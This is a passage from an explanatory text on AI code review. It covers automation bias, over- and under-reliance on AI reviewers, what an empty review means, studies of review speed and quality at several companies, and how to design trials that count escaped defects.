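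A team can also have the author deal with the AI's comments before anyone else reads the change. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring this, and one WirelessCar participant thought the assistant would be more useful before a review than during one. The human reviewer would then have fewer comments and flagged lines to attend to, and could have more time for harder questions. In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and interviewees said AI was partly responsible for clearing away small problems.

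But this happens only if the comments are resolved before the colleague starts his review. If the null warning is still open, it can draw his attention to missing values, when the more important question may be whether the shop should charge tax on gift cards at all. The author can be distracted in the same way, and may fix the three lines that the AI mentioned without looking again at the other five.

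A team could test the effect of reading the AI's comments first by hiding them on a random half of its pull requests until the human reviewer has submitted their own. It could then compare how many real problems reviewers report in each half, counting only lines the AI didn't flag. If they report clearly more when the comments are hidden, the comments have been drawing their attention away from those lines.

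## When do people rely on an AI reviewer too much or too little?

A developer says he doesn't trust the AI reviewer. Yet on a busy Friday he opens a change to the checkout page, sees no AI comments, skims the code and approves it. Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, so he can have little trust in the tool and still rely on it heavily. Another developer may think highly of the tool but still check every comment it makes on payment code. Surveys mostly record trust, so they can miss the reliance that lets defects through.

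Whether people rely on a tool too much or too little depends on how good it is at the task. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A human reviewer with calibrated trust relies on a system as much as its reliability on the task justifies. They might accept most of the AI's warnings about missing values but give little weight to its comments on whether gift cards should be taxed, which depends on rules it may not have had access to.

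### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They traced disuse mainly to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the problem is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. An AI reviewer has the same flaw if it posts mostly false alarms because most code is sound. Their third term, "abuse", covers designers and managers who automate a job without considering how people will then perform. A manager would be doing this if he turned on automatic review and halved the time allowed for human review.

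Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), describes two forms of over-reliance. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, and it occurs when other tasks compete for attention. The colleague is complacent if he has six pull requests waiting and stops looking for missing values because the AI caught the last dozen. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

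| What happened in the AI review | If the colleague relies on it | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It correctly warned that gift card pages will crash | The author fixes the crash | The crash reaches customers |
| It wrongly warned that the page adds tax twice | The author deletes a needed line and the shop stops charging tax (commission error) | He checks and dismisses the warning |
| It posted nothing, and the code rounds the tax wrongly | He approves the mistake (omission error) | He may find the mistake himself |
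| It posted nothing, and the code is sound | He saves time | He spends time confirming that the code is sound |

The single crash that gets through in the first row could be an honest misjudgement. It would be disuse if the colleague habitually ignored warnings that deserve his attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. They found both problems in beginners and experts, so a team can't assume that its most senior developer will avoid them.

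### Where the 26% figure comes from

Writers on human oversight often repeat the claim that people are 26% more likely to follow wrong advice when it comes from a computer. The figure probably comes from a systematic review of research on decision support, which Goddard reports at length in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Goddard screened 13,821 papers, kept 74 studies and pooled the results of four that had similar methods and high quality scores.

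All four studies were clinical. In three, participants interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without an incorrect computer reading. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in handwritten or computer-generated drug infusion orders. People made the error in 231 of 427 decisions with the computer's output (54%) and in 172 of 407 without it (42%). After weighting the studies, Goddard calculated a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

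In relative terms, the risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher with incorrect computer output than with none. The difference in the raw counts was about 12 percentage points. Even in the comparison group, which had no computer output, more than two in five decisions were wrong. In two of the four studies, the confidence interval included no effect.

Another measure is how often people abandon a correct answer after consulting the system. In four other clinical studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, but the share of correct answers still rose from 29% to 50% with the system.

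A more recent experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These drops seem to be measured from cases with a correct suggestion, which had raised the starting point, so they can't be compared directly with Goddard's 26%.

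The effects in code review are probably in the same direction, but the figures from these studies don't apply to it. A developer can run the code, read the file that a comment cites or ask the author, which should make a wrong comment easier to catch than a wrong reading of an electrocardiogram. The pooled studies also used much older systems, and Goddard notes that few healthcare studies stated how reliable the system was. Most importantly, the 26% covers only commission errors, so it doesn't estimate how often people miss a defect because an AI reviewer posted nothing.

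### What is known about developers

There is little direct evidence from code review. Experiments that deliberately give developers wrong AI review comments, or tell them that faulty code is fine, are hard to find. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes developers' responses to AI review comments as underexplored, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the open challenges.

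In the closest experiment, by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code (summarised in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*). Some revisions were incorrect, and each was labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Developers also have to accept or refuse an AI reviewer's suggested edits, so they may well approve more wrong edits when these are hard to check.

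The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger randomised study, outside software, in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Code review has a similar imbalance in effort, since an author can apply a suggested edit with a few clicks but may need half an hour to show that it is wrong.

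Well-written comments might add to overreliance. Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, interviewed 20 engineers about reviews of their own code by peers and by ChatGPT. Participants found the AI's feedback easier to process, and seemed more inclined to adopt it, when it was clear, concise, neutral in tone and actionable. False comments can have all of these useful qualities too.

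Over-reliance can also look like a sensible division of labour. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed trusted AI review to clear up many defects, and said they reviewed at a high level with less concern. This is a good use of their time if the AI catches nearly all the small defects, but if it catches only half, they are letting the rest through, and they could not tell from their ordinary work which is happening.

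### What an empty review can mean

A survey respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would ignore problems because they assumed that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The paper treats this as over-reliance. The respondent was predicting what others might do, but the assumption is natural, since a human colleague who comments on a variable name has presumably also read the line below it.

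An AI reviewer may post nothing because the code has no defects, because it can't recognise a defect (perhaps the gift card code is in a repository it can't read), or because a later filter dropped a defect that an agent had found. The colleague sees the same empty review in all three cases. A failed run can also look similar if he checks only the status.

How much an empty review should reassure him depends on how often the tool also stays silent about bad code. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a serious defect. The AI reviewer comments on half of these and also on a fifth of the 80 sound changes. It therefore posts nothing on 10 defective changes and 64 sound ones:

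10 ÷ (10 + 64) ≈ 13.5%

The chance of a serious defect has fallen from 20% to 13.5%, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't justify skipping the code. If the AI also commented on half of the sound changes, an empty review would be equally common for sound and defective changes, and the chance would stay at 20%. It would also stay at 20% if the AI couldn't recognise any of the serious defects, such as a misunderstanding of the tax rules, and commented on sound and defective changes equally often for other reasons.

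Some researchers separate how people respond to an alarm from how they respond to its absence. Goddard cites work by Dixon that uses "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for behaviour when the system indicates that all is well. A developer can do badly at one and well at the other. A developer might also comply too little and rely too much, disputing every comment but approving any change that has none.

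*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are said to defer most when a machine advises that a case is normal. The experiments Goddard reviewed are less consistent. One aviation study found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors, while two others found more commission than omission errors. It is therefore uncertain whether a false all-clear does more harm in code review than a wrong comment. A false all-clear does leave less to check, because a wrong comment is attached to a specific line.

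An AI reviewer could make a review with no comments less ambiguous by listing which files it opened, which kinds of defect it looked for, which checks did not finish and how many findings it discarded. For the tax change, a note such as "did not inspect the gift card repository" would give the colleague a place to start. A long standard disclaimer would be less useful because he would soon stop reading it.

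### When a person and an AI find less than the person alone

Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects. The colleague would find 60 of them alone, and the AI reviewer finds 50. Assume that the two are independent, so the colleague is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the AI has found it. If he acts on every correct comment and stays as careful as before, he also finds 60% of the 50 defects that the AI missed:

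50 + 0.60 × 50 = 80

Now suppose the AI's presence makes him less careful, and he finds only 30% of the defects it missed:

50 + 0.30 × 50 = 65

At 20%, the two together find 60 defects, as many as he found alone. Below 20%, the shop would catch more defects without the AI reviewer.

In the middle case, the colleague is less attentive and finds only half as many of the remaining defects as he could, so the shop misses 15 defects he would otherwise have caught. This loss would be easy to overlook because the shop still catches 65 defects instead of 60, which makes the tool seem modestly successful.

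The break-even point depends on how good each of them is alone. If the colleague finds a share H of the defects and the AI a smaller share A, he must find at least this share of what the AI misses:

(H − A) ÷ (1 − A) = (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

An AI that found 70% of defects would beat his 60% even if he approved everything unread. Better models therefore reduce how many defects complacency can let through, but defects differ in severity. Of 100 defects, the 30 missed might include the wrong tax on gift cards, while many of the 70 found might be trivial.

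It is again generous to assume that the human reviewer and the AI find defects independently. Suppose he would find 80% of the AI's 50 defects on his own but only 40% of the other 50, which still gives him a total of 60. If he stays fully careful, he and the AI together then find 70 defects instead of 80. The break-even point is still 20%, so the AI adds nothing to the total once his detection rate for the defects it misses has halved from 40%.

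The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far detection might fall. Participants given GPT-4's reviews started with an average of 42% of the planted problems and finished with a median of 50%. If they kept all the planted problems GPT-4 had found, they found 14% of the ones it missed (8 of every 58). If they kept 89%, the average for all the issues GPT-4 raised, they found about 22% of the ones it missed. Unaided participants found 50% of all the planted problems, though perhaps fewer of the ones GPT-4 missed. This estimate mixes a mean with a median and comes from a small experiment, so it can't establish that the AI made anyone less careful, but it does suggest that the hypothetical fall to 30% isn't extreme.

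The arithmetic is kinder to someone who relies on the AI too little. Suppose the colleague reads all the code as carefully as before but ignores half of the AI's correct comments. He still finds 60% of those 25 defects himself:

25 + 0.60 × 25 + 0.60 × 50 = 70

If he ignored every comment, he would be back at 60, having lost only what the AI could have added. As long as he keeps reading the code, ignoring comments can't leave the shop worse off than it was without the tool, but relying on them too much can. Too little trust could also leave it worse off if he reads a correct warning, wrongly convinces himself that it is false, and so passes a defect he would otherwise have caught.

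### Does the source itself put people off?

A developer may dismiss a warning because the last twenty of that kind were false, which is evidence about the tool's reliability, or just because a bot posted it. The pull request looks the same in both cases, so low response rates are weak evidence of prejudice against machines. The low adoption rate of AI agents' edits is weak evidence too, because people and agents proposed different edits.

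A fair test would show developers the same correct comment under a person's name and under a bot's. The available experiments mostly vary the stated author of code instead. Rahman and colleagues describe an eye-tracking and neuroimaging study by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students were less likely to accept pull requests labelled as machine-made. The association was small, and the supposed author was an automated repair tool from before language models. Singh's much larger experiment found no supported effect of the label. In a third study, with 28 students, disclosing that code came from a language model increased some kinds of checking effort and improved some measures of performance. Knowing the source can therefore make people check code more carefully without judging it unfairly.

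Developers describe themselves as more sceptical. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If they were still uncertain after a review, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers concern AI as an author. People who demand more proof from an AI author might also demand more from an AI reviewer, but the survey didn't cover this.

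A correct comment might also be easier to accept from a machine. Alami and colleagues found that criticism from peers could provoke defensiveness and avoidance, while AI feedback seemed less emotionally difficult to receive. An author who would argue with a rival's warning about the gift card crash might just fix it if an AI reported it.

When human reviewers at Ubisoft posted AI-drafted comments, developers changed the surrounding code about as often as they did after comments written by people. A person's endorsement may have removed any prejudice against AI comments, or the few drafts that reviewers chose to post may have been good. A team that wants to reduce unfair dismissals can have a named developer confirm serious findings, although this takes up some of the time that automatic review was meant to save.

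### Confidence labels and evidence

If over-reliance and disuse both come from misjudging the tool, showing a confidence level for each AI comment may help. Goddard describes one study in which people relied on a system more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one fixed figure for the whole system. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), practitioners designed something similar, a tool for reviewing AI-written code that marks the risk of each line and file. After watching an animated demonstration, 52% of 43 respondents expected to need less effort to judge what to trust, but the study did not measure whether their judgements improved.

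A confidence label helps only if it is accurate. If 100 comments are labeled "90% sure" and only 60 are correct, people may accept the other 40 because of the label. A team can test the labels by checking a sample of comments at each confidence level, and should do this on its own code because precision varies between projects. If the reviewer leaves no comments, there is no label to help people judge whether it missed a problem.

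*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. Three fluent paragraphs on why a gift card might lack a tax category could persuade the colleague without helping him check. A short test that opens a gift card page and crashes would confirm the problem in seconds, and if the test passed, he could dismiss the warning with equal confidence. Evidence that is easy to check should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

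The wording and position of advice may also matter. Goddard reports that wrong advice was more likely to change people's decisions when it was prominent. She also cites a suggestion that displays describing a situation lead to less over-reliance than commands do, because a command lets people skip a step in the decision, which is tempting under time pressure. "The category is empty for gift cards" describes a situation, while "Add a null check" is a command. Most AI reviewers' comments include a proposed fix, so a team could ask for the fix to stay collapsed until the author has looked at the problem.

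### Deciding first, and having someone else decide

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same research summary in *Trusting the Tool*. In code review, the platform would hide the AI's comments until the colleague has submitted his own, as the shop might do in its experiment. The evidence for this remedy is better than for most others, but it comes from other kinds of decisions. The remedy may also encourage under-reliance. Someone who has just declared the tax code sound has a reason to resist a warning that it isn't, and Goddard cites research on people giving too little weight to advice that conflicts with their own opinion. A team that hides comments should also count how many correct ones people reject afterwards.

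Findings conflict on whether it helps to warn reviewers about automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. These findings can both be right, since training may reduce the bias without preventing it. A one-off warning is worth the ten minutes it takes, but the team shouldn't count on it.

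Adding a second human reviewer could also help less than expected. In the same flight simulation, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A second code reviewer would probably help more if they didn't see the AI's comments.

Goddard found two experiments in which making people answerable for their decisions increased their vigilance and one in which it had no effect. In the third experiment, participants who felt accountable still made fewer errors. If that pattern holds for developers, an approval rule that names the colleague as responsible will help mainly if he feels responsible.

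### Planting defects

None of these remedies shows whether the shop's reviewers still find defects that the AI misses. To measure that, the shop can plant known defects in code under review, keep the AI from commenting on them, and count how many the reviewers report. This estimates the number that the result of the joint example depends on. The shop can also insert a few false AI comments to measure commission errors and a few verified correct ones to measure disuse.

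Small samples make the results imprecise. If the colleague finds 12 of 20 planted defects, an approximate 95% range for his true rate is:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.39 to 0.81

That would rule out the harmful 20% but could hide a serious loss of attention. The shop would do better to pool results across its reviewers, which would also make the exercise feel less like a test of individual performance. It should put planted defects only on branches that can't be merged, and tell everyone that they exist without saying where.

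Planting deliberate failures might itself keep people alert. Goddard cites studies in which people monitored a system more vigilantly when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant. A developer who knows that some empty reviews are tests also has a reason to read the code. But too many deliberate failures could make a good AI reviewer look unreliable and lead developers to rely on it too little.

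The timing of a test for complacency also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested how people coped with a system's first failure after it had repeatedly worked, and distinguished between wrong advice and missing advice. In the shop's first week with an AI reviewer, everyone is probably still checking it, so a planted defect would reveal little about complacency. The test would be more informative months later, when the AI has caught every missing null check anyone can remember and then posts nothing about the next one.

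## Does AI review make reviews faster or software better?

After a year with the AI reviewer, the shop's manager has to decide whether to keep paying for it. She wants to know whether changes reach customers sooner and whether fewer of them turn out to be broken. She can easily look up speed, because the platform records when each pull request opened and merged. Quality is harder to measure, because she would have to count escaped defects, which pass review and come to light later in the running shop, and have someone trace each one back to the change that caused it. Researchers have the same difficulty, so they have published much more about speed than about escaped defects.

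### Faster decisions in open-source projects

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They split each project's history into three eras. The first lasts until a language-model reviewer takes part in a review, the second until an AI agent does, and the third runs from then on. Every project had more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each era. They then grouped the projects by how quickly AI reviewers had spread.

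| Adoption pattern | Share of projects | Pull requests with an AI reviewer, second era | Third era | Days per 1,000 lines, first era | Change by third era |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8% | 36% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Rapid once agents arrived | 32% | 19% | 76% | 10.4 | −4.5 |
| Rapid from the start | 22% | 91% | 93% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |

Of the three groups, only the two that had been slowest got faster. By the third era, all three took between 5.3 and 6.0 days per 1,000 lines, so the earliest adopters may have had less delay to remove.

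The measure divides the time from opening to decision by the size of the change, so reviews of larger changes can score as faster even when nobody waits any less. A team that decides on a 200-line change in one day scores 5 days per 1,000 lines, but if the change has 400 lines, the score is 2.5. In the two groups that got faster, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, which could produce some of the gain. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because the researchers also estimated the chance that a decision would take more than two days, whatever the size of the change. When an agent commented first, this chance was 36% lower than with human-only review in the gradual group and 26% lower in the group that adopted agents rapidly, but 42% higher among the earliest adopters.

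In 75% to 95% of the reviews that an agent started or several agents joined, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment, such as "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The summary may have saved that reviewer half an hour of getting oriented. He may also have relied on it instead of reading the code, and the decision would have come just as quickly.

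Zhong and colleagues found that reviews were slower when people commented first and an older language-model reviewer joined in. These reviews had a median of four human comments, compared with two in human-only reviews. The AI may have caused extra discussion, or difficult changes may attract more comments from both people and AI. The researchers describe their results as associations, and their data can't separate these explanations.

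### Two companies with opposite results

Reviews got slower at Beko, a home appliance maker, after the company introduced a GPT-4-based reviewer that comments unasked. *Automated Code Review In Practice* compares 4,335 pull requests from before and after the change in three projects.

| | Time to close, before | After | Human comments per pull request, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
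| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The overall increase is 42%. Beko's developers had rarely commented on each other's code, so the AI had little human review to replace, and it added 3.65 comments per pull request for authors to deal with. Beko also began requiring authors to label how they had handled each comment before they could close a pull request, which would take time whether or not the comments were useful. Much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The one project that got faster is also the one where human comments fell by almost four fifths. Three projects are too few to establish a link, but some of the time saved there may have come from colleagues reviewing less.

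In the study's best-known result, authors marked 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments as "Resolved", a label meant to show that they had implemented the suggestion. The share ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another. The researchers counted 88 commits made after the AI's comments and before a human's, compared with about 1,040 comments marked as resolved. One commit can settle several comments, and authors may have made other fixes later, but the researchers acknowledge that some people may have clicked "Resolved" without making the change. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* also cautions that a resolved comment is not proof of a repair.

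Ten of the 22 people who answered Beko's survey thought the AI had sped up development, and three thought it had slowed it down. They may have been judging their own work rather than the time to close, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on surveys for this question.

Atlassian, whose products include the code-hosting platform Bitbucket, had the opposite result. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that Atlassian's own teams used for a year in more than 1,900 repositories. Between January and July 2025, the median pull request with AI comments took 14.35 hours from opening to merging, 31% less than the 20.73 hours for the median one without them. Pull requests with AI comments also had fewer human comments, at 2.87 each instead of 4.45.

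Atlassian didn't randomly assign which pull requests got comments. The tool posts nothing if it finds nothing worth raising or if its filters remove every candidate comment, so pull requests without comments may differ from the rest in size, subject or author. The comparison doesn't adjust for these differences.

To check for such bias, the researchers also ran an interrupted time series analysis, which looks for a shift at the moment of a change. It covered all pull requests in these repositories week by week, from 52 weeks before the general rollout to 24 weeks after it. Both the median time and the number of human comments fell significantly. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which pull requests received comments. But anything else that Atlassian changed early in 2025, such as its coding tools, would look like an effect of the reviewer. The weeks before the rollout also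 include the December holidays, when pull requests probably wait longest, while the weeks after it don't.

The two companies' results can both be right. Atlassian's developers wrote many more comments to begin with, and its tool filtered its comments down to about two per pull request. Google's trial of AutoCommenter found no significant change in review time. So the manager can't assume the shop will get faster. She would learn more from the shop's own records than from either company's average.

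### Lower merge rates when only an AI comments

Some researchers have used the share of pull requests that merge to gauge how well AI review works. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests written by coding agents and compared those in which nobody had formally approved the change or asked for revisions in a review.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
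|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

Between 61% and 68% of pull requests merged when both people and an AI had commented. Part of the gap between the two rows comes from pull requests that are still open. Among pull requests with a final decision, 56% merged when only an AI had commented and 76% when only people had.

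Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people. That may be true, but a gap in merge rates like this one could appear even if the AI reviewer affected no decisions. Suppose coding agents submit 100 pull requests to a project. The project's maintainers comment on 60 and merge 42 of them, or 70%. They don't comment on the other 40, either because the change is obviously fine or because nobody wants it, and they merge 18 of these, or 45%. Without an AI reviewer, those 40 never enter the data, because the study includes only pull requests with at least one review comment. If the maintainers switch on an AI reviewer that comments on everything but changes none of their decisions, all 40 enter the data as "reviewed only by AI". A researcher who compared those 40 with the reviewed pull requests in a similar project without AI would find merge rates of 45% and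 70%.

A human comment often means that somebody was interested in the change. The study also sorted pull requests by who commented, so a person who read a change and merged or closed it without commenting doesn't count as a reviewer. A low merge rate isn't necessarily bad, because a good reviewer keeps bad code from being merged.

To find out why so many of these pull requests failed, the researchers calculated a "signal ratio" for the 98 that only an AI had commented on and that closed without merging:

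signal ratio = comments about critical or important problems ÷ all comments

Chowdhury and colleagues identified such comments by keywords and checked the matches by hand. Critical problems included crashes, security holes and changes that break other programs, and important ones included poor performance and code that would be hard to maintain. In 59 of the 98 pull requests, the ratio was 30% or less. They infer that noisy comments were a substantial cause of the failures, but they didn't calculate the ratio for the 127 pull requests that merged. If the comments on those were equally noisy, noise wouldn't explain why the others failed.

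The ratio is also a rough measure. A comment such as "gift cards have no category here" describes a serious bug but might contain none of the keywords. These pull requests had only a few comments each, and when there is just one, the ratio can only be 0% or 100%. GitHub's security scanner had the most pull requests in the sample, 36 of the 98, and it is a different kind of product from the reviewers described so far.

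### Indirect signs of quality

Zhong and colleagues looked for six "review smells", which are patterns in the review record that may point to a weak review. The smells are:

- a decision that takes more than two days
- a change of more than 500 lines
- more than three rounds of requested changes
- a description that is empty or gives no context
- no reviewer besides the author
- "Review Buddies", where one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests

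In the second and third eras, 69% to 76% of pull requests with human-only review had at least one smell, depending on the group and era. With AI reviewers involved, the range was 78% to 94%. No combination of people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and smells.

Most of the difference comes from the Review Buddies smell, which affected 16% of pull requests with human-only review and more than half of those with AI. The rule for this smell counts an AI as a reviewer. The AI reviewer at the shop comments on every pull request, so the rule would flag every author there for having the same reviewer at least half the time, even if five colleagues take turns reading their code. The rules can also make AI review look better, because a change that only an AI has read no longer counts as having no reviewer. The higher totals are therefore weak evidence that AI made the reviews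 worse.

Smells also describe the review process and don't count the defects that reviewers miss. A 600-line change can be free of defects, and a colleague who rarely reviews the author's work can promptly approve an eight-line change that charges the wrong tax.

Measurements of the code itself have a similar limit. In their study of review conversations, Zhong and colleagues compared files before and after 8,985 suggested edits that authors had adopted. Edits suggested by AI agents added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for edits suggested by people. Agents' edits also slightly increased cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a program, while people's slightly reduced it. Simpler code is usually easier to maintain, but added complexity can improve code, as when a null check adds a path and prevents a crash.

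Reverts are a closer measure of defects, because a revert undoes a merged change, usually after something went wrong. Anthropic says the team that builds Claude Code, its coding agent, more than doubled its number of merged pull requests from June to September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. Help Net Security reported the figures, which nobody outside the company has audited.

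The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall while the number rises. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5%, or 50, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, or 60. Each change would be safer, but the team would have more failures to deal with. The revert rate also excludes bugs that the team fixes with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and coding agents make such fixes quicker. Finally, the September changes had less time to go wrong before Anthropic published the figures.

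The figures also can't isolate the effect of AI review, because there was no comparison group and automated review was one part of a broader review process. The team's output was probably rising anyway. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, from January 2026, reported 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day as the company's engineers adopted Claude Code. It called pull requests an incomplete measure of speed but a close proxy for what teams care about. By the second quarter, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude's code improved over the summer, the reverted share could have fallen without any change in review.

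Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how the software company went from about 30 merges on its busiest weekdays to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code. Incidents, meaning failures in its running systems, grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so the risk per change apparently stayed about the same. That makes these figures a useful contrast to Anthropic's, though they don't isolate the effect of review either.

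### What a team may stop learning

None of these measures would show a loss of shared knowledge. In the review conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, while AI agents' comments were almost all about improvements or defects. A question such as "Can a gift card get here?" teaches both people something about the shop, but it also delays the merge, so the review looks worse by every measure of speed.

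The percentages alone don't show that AI review reduces such questions, because a team can have both kinds of comment. Whether it does depends on which comments people stop writing. As a rough illustration, if 31% of Atlassian's human comments had also been attempts to understand the code, that would be about 1.4 of the 4.45 per pull request. If people then cut back equally on every kind of comment, about 0.9 of the remaining 2.87 would be such attempts. If they stopped writing only the small corrections that the AI now makes, all 1.4 would remain and the team would have lost little.

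Atlassian's own tests suggest that the AI rarely makes the same points as human reviewers. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues examined 1,468 past pull requests with human comments and found that at least one AI comment matched a human one in both place and meaning in only 7% of them. The AI's other comments may still have been useful. But if colleagues now write a third fewer comments, some of the points they used to make may go unmade.

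Many developers expect AI review to weaken a team's understanding of its code and sense of responsibility for it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to analyse a sample of 3,100 articles and discussion threads, and built a theory of how AI affects review from the claims they found. In this theory, careful reading helps several people understand a piece of code and feel responsible for it, and automated review weakens both effects. The team then builds up "comprehension debt", code that works but that nobody can explain, and later reviews suffer because the reviewers know less. Practitioners disagreed about the effect on code quality, with some reporting that AI reviewers catch real defects and others that they miss the important ones. The theory is based on practitioners' beliefs, and Agarwal and colleagues offer it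 as something to test.

By contrast, none of the 22 respondents to Beko's survey reported harm to knowledge sharing. Nine saw no effect and eight saw a positive one. But they had used the tool for less than a year, and a team may not notice what it has stopped learning until the only developer who remembers an old part of the code has left.

### A trial that would count escaped defects

More records of ordinary work are unlikely to settle the matter. Agarwal and colleagues compared how often pull requests from coding agents and from people received independent review. The rate for agents' pull requests was higher or lower than the rate for people's depending on whether the developer who started the agent counted as an independent reviewer or as the author, and both choices are defensible.

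A randomised trial would avoid many of these problems. A company could switch AI comments on for a random half of its pull requests and keep the rules for human review the same in both halves. It would then follow every merged change for six months, count the defects that reached customers and grade them by severity. The people tracing a defect to a change shouldn't know whether the AI had commented on it. A change should stay in its assigned half even if the AI posted nothing or failed to run, because otherwise the trial would have the same selection problem as Atlassian's comparison.

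Such a trial has to be large, because escaped defects are rare. Suppose 2% of changes cause one and AI review would cut this to 1.5%. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, each half needs this many changes:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

The total is about 21,600 changes. A company that merges 50 changes a week would need more than eight years to collect that many. Atlassian's comparison covered 86,614 pull requests from about seven months, so a company with that volume could collect enough in about two months.

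Randomising individual pull requests has one serious weakness. If AI comments make the colleague less careful, he may carry the habit over to changes without them. Both halves would then get worse, and the comparison would hide the harm. The company could instead randomise whole teams, so that some work with the AI reviewer for a year and others without it. It could then also test shared knowledge, for example by checking whether a developer who didn't write a piece of code can repair it without help.

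Randomising teams takes many more changes, because pull requests from one team resemble each other. With 500 changes per team and a correlation of 0.01 between changes from the same team, the required number grows by this factor:

1 + (500 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 6

Each group would need about 65,000 changes, or 130 teams. Only a very large company could do this alone, but several smaller ones could pool their results if they agreed on what counts as an escaped defect.

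## Who is responsible when an AI reviewer misses a defect?

Suppose the shop starts selling mugs printed with customers' photos, and builds an app where customers can view and delete the pictures they have uploaded. The author's code checks that the user requesting a picture has logged in, but not that the picture belongs to them. Every picture has a number, so anyone with an account can change the number in a request and see or delete a stranger's pictures.

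The AI reviewer comments only on a variable name and rates the pull request ready to approve. The code that records which customer owns which picture is in another repository that the administrator never connected to the tool. The colleague has six pull requests to finish before a sales campaign begins that evening. He sees that the tests have passed, reads the diff for three minutes and approves. Two weeks later, one customer reports seeing a stranger's holiday pictures, and another finds that his own are gone.

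### Four kinds of responsibility

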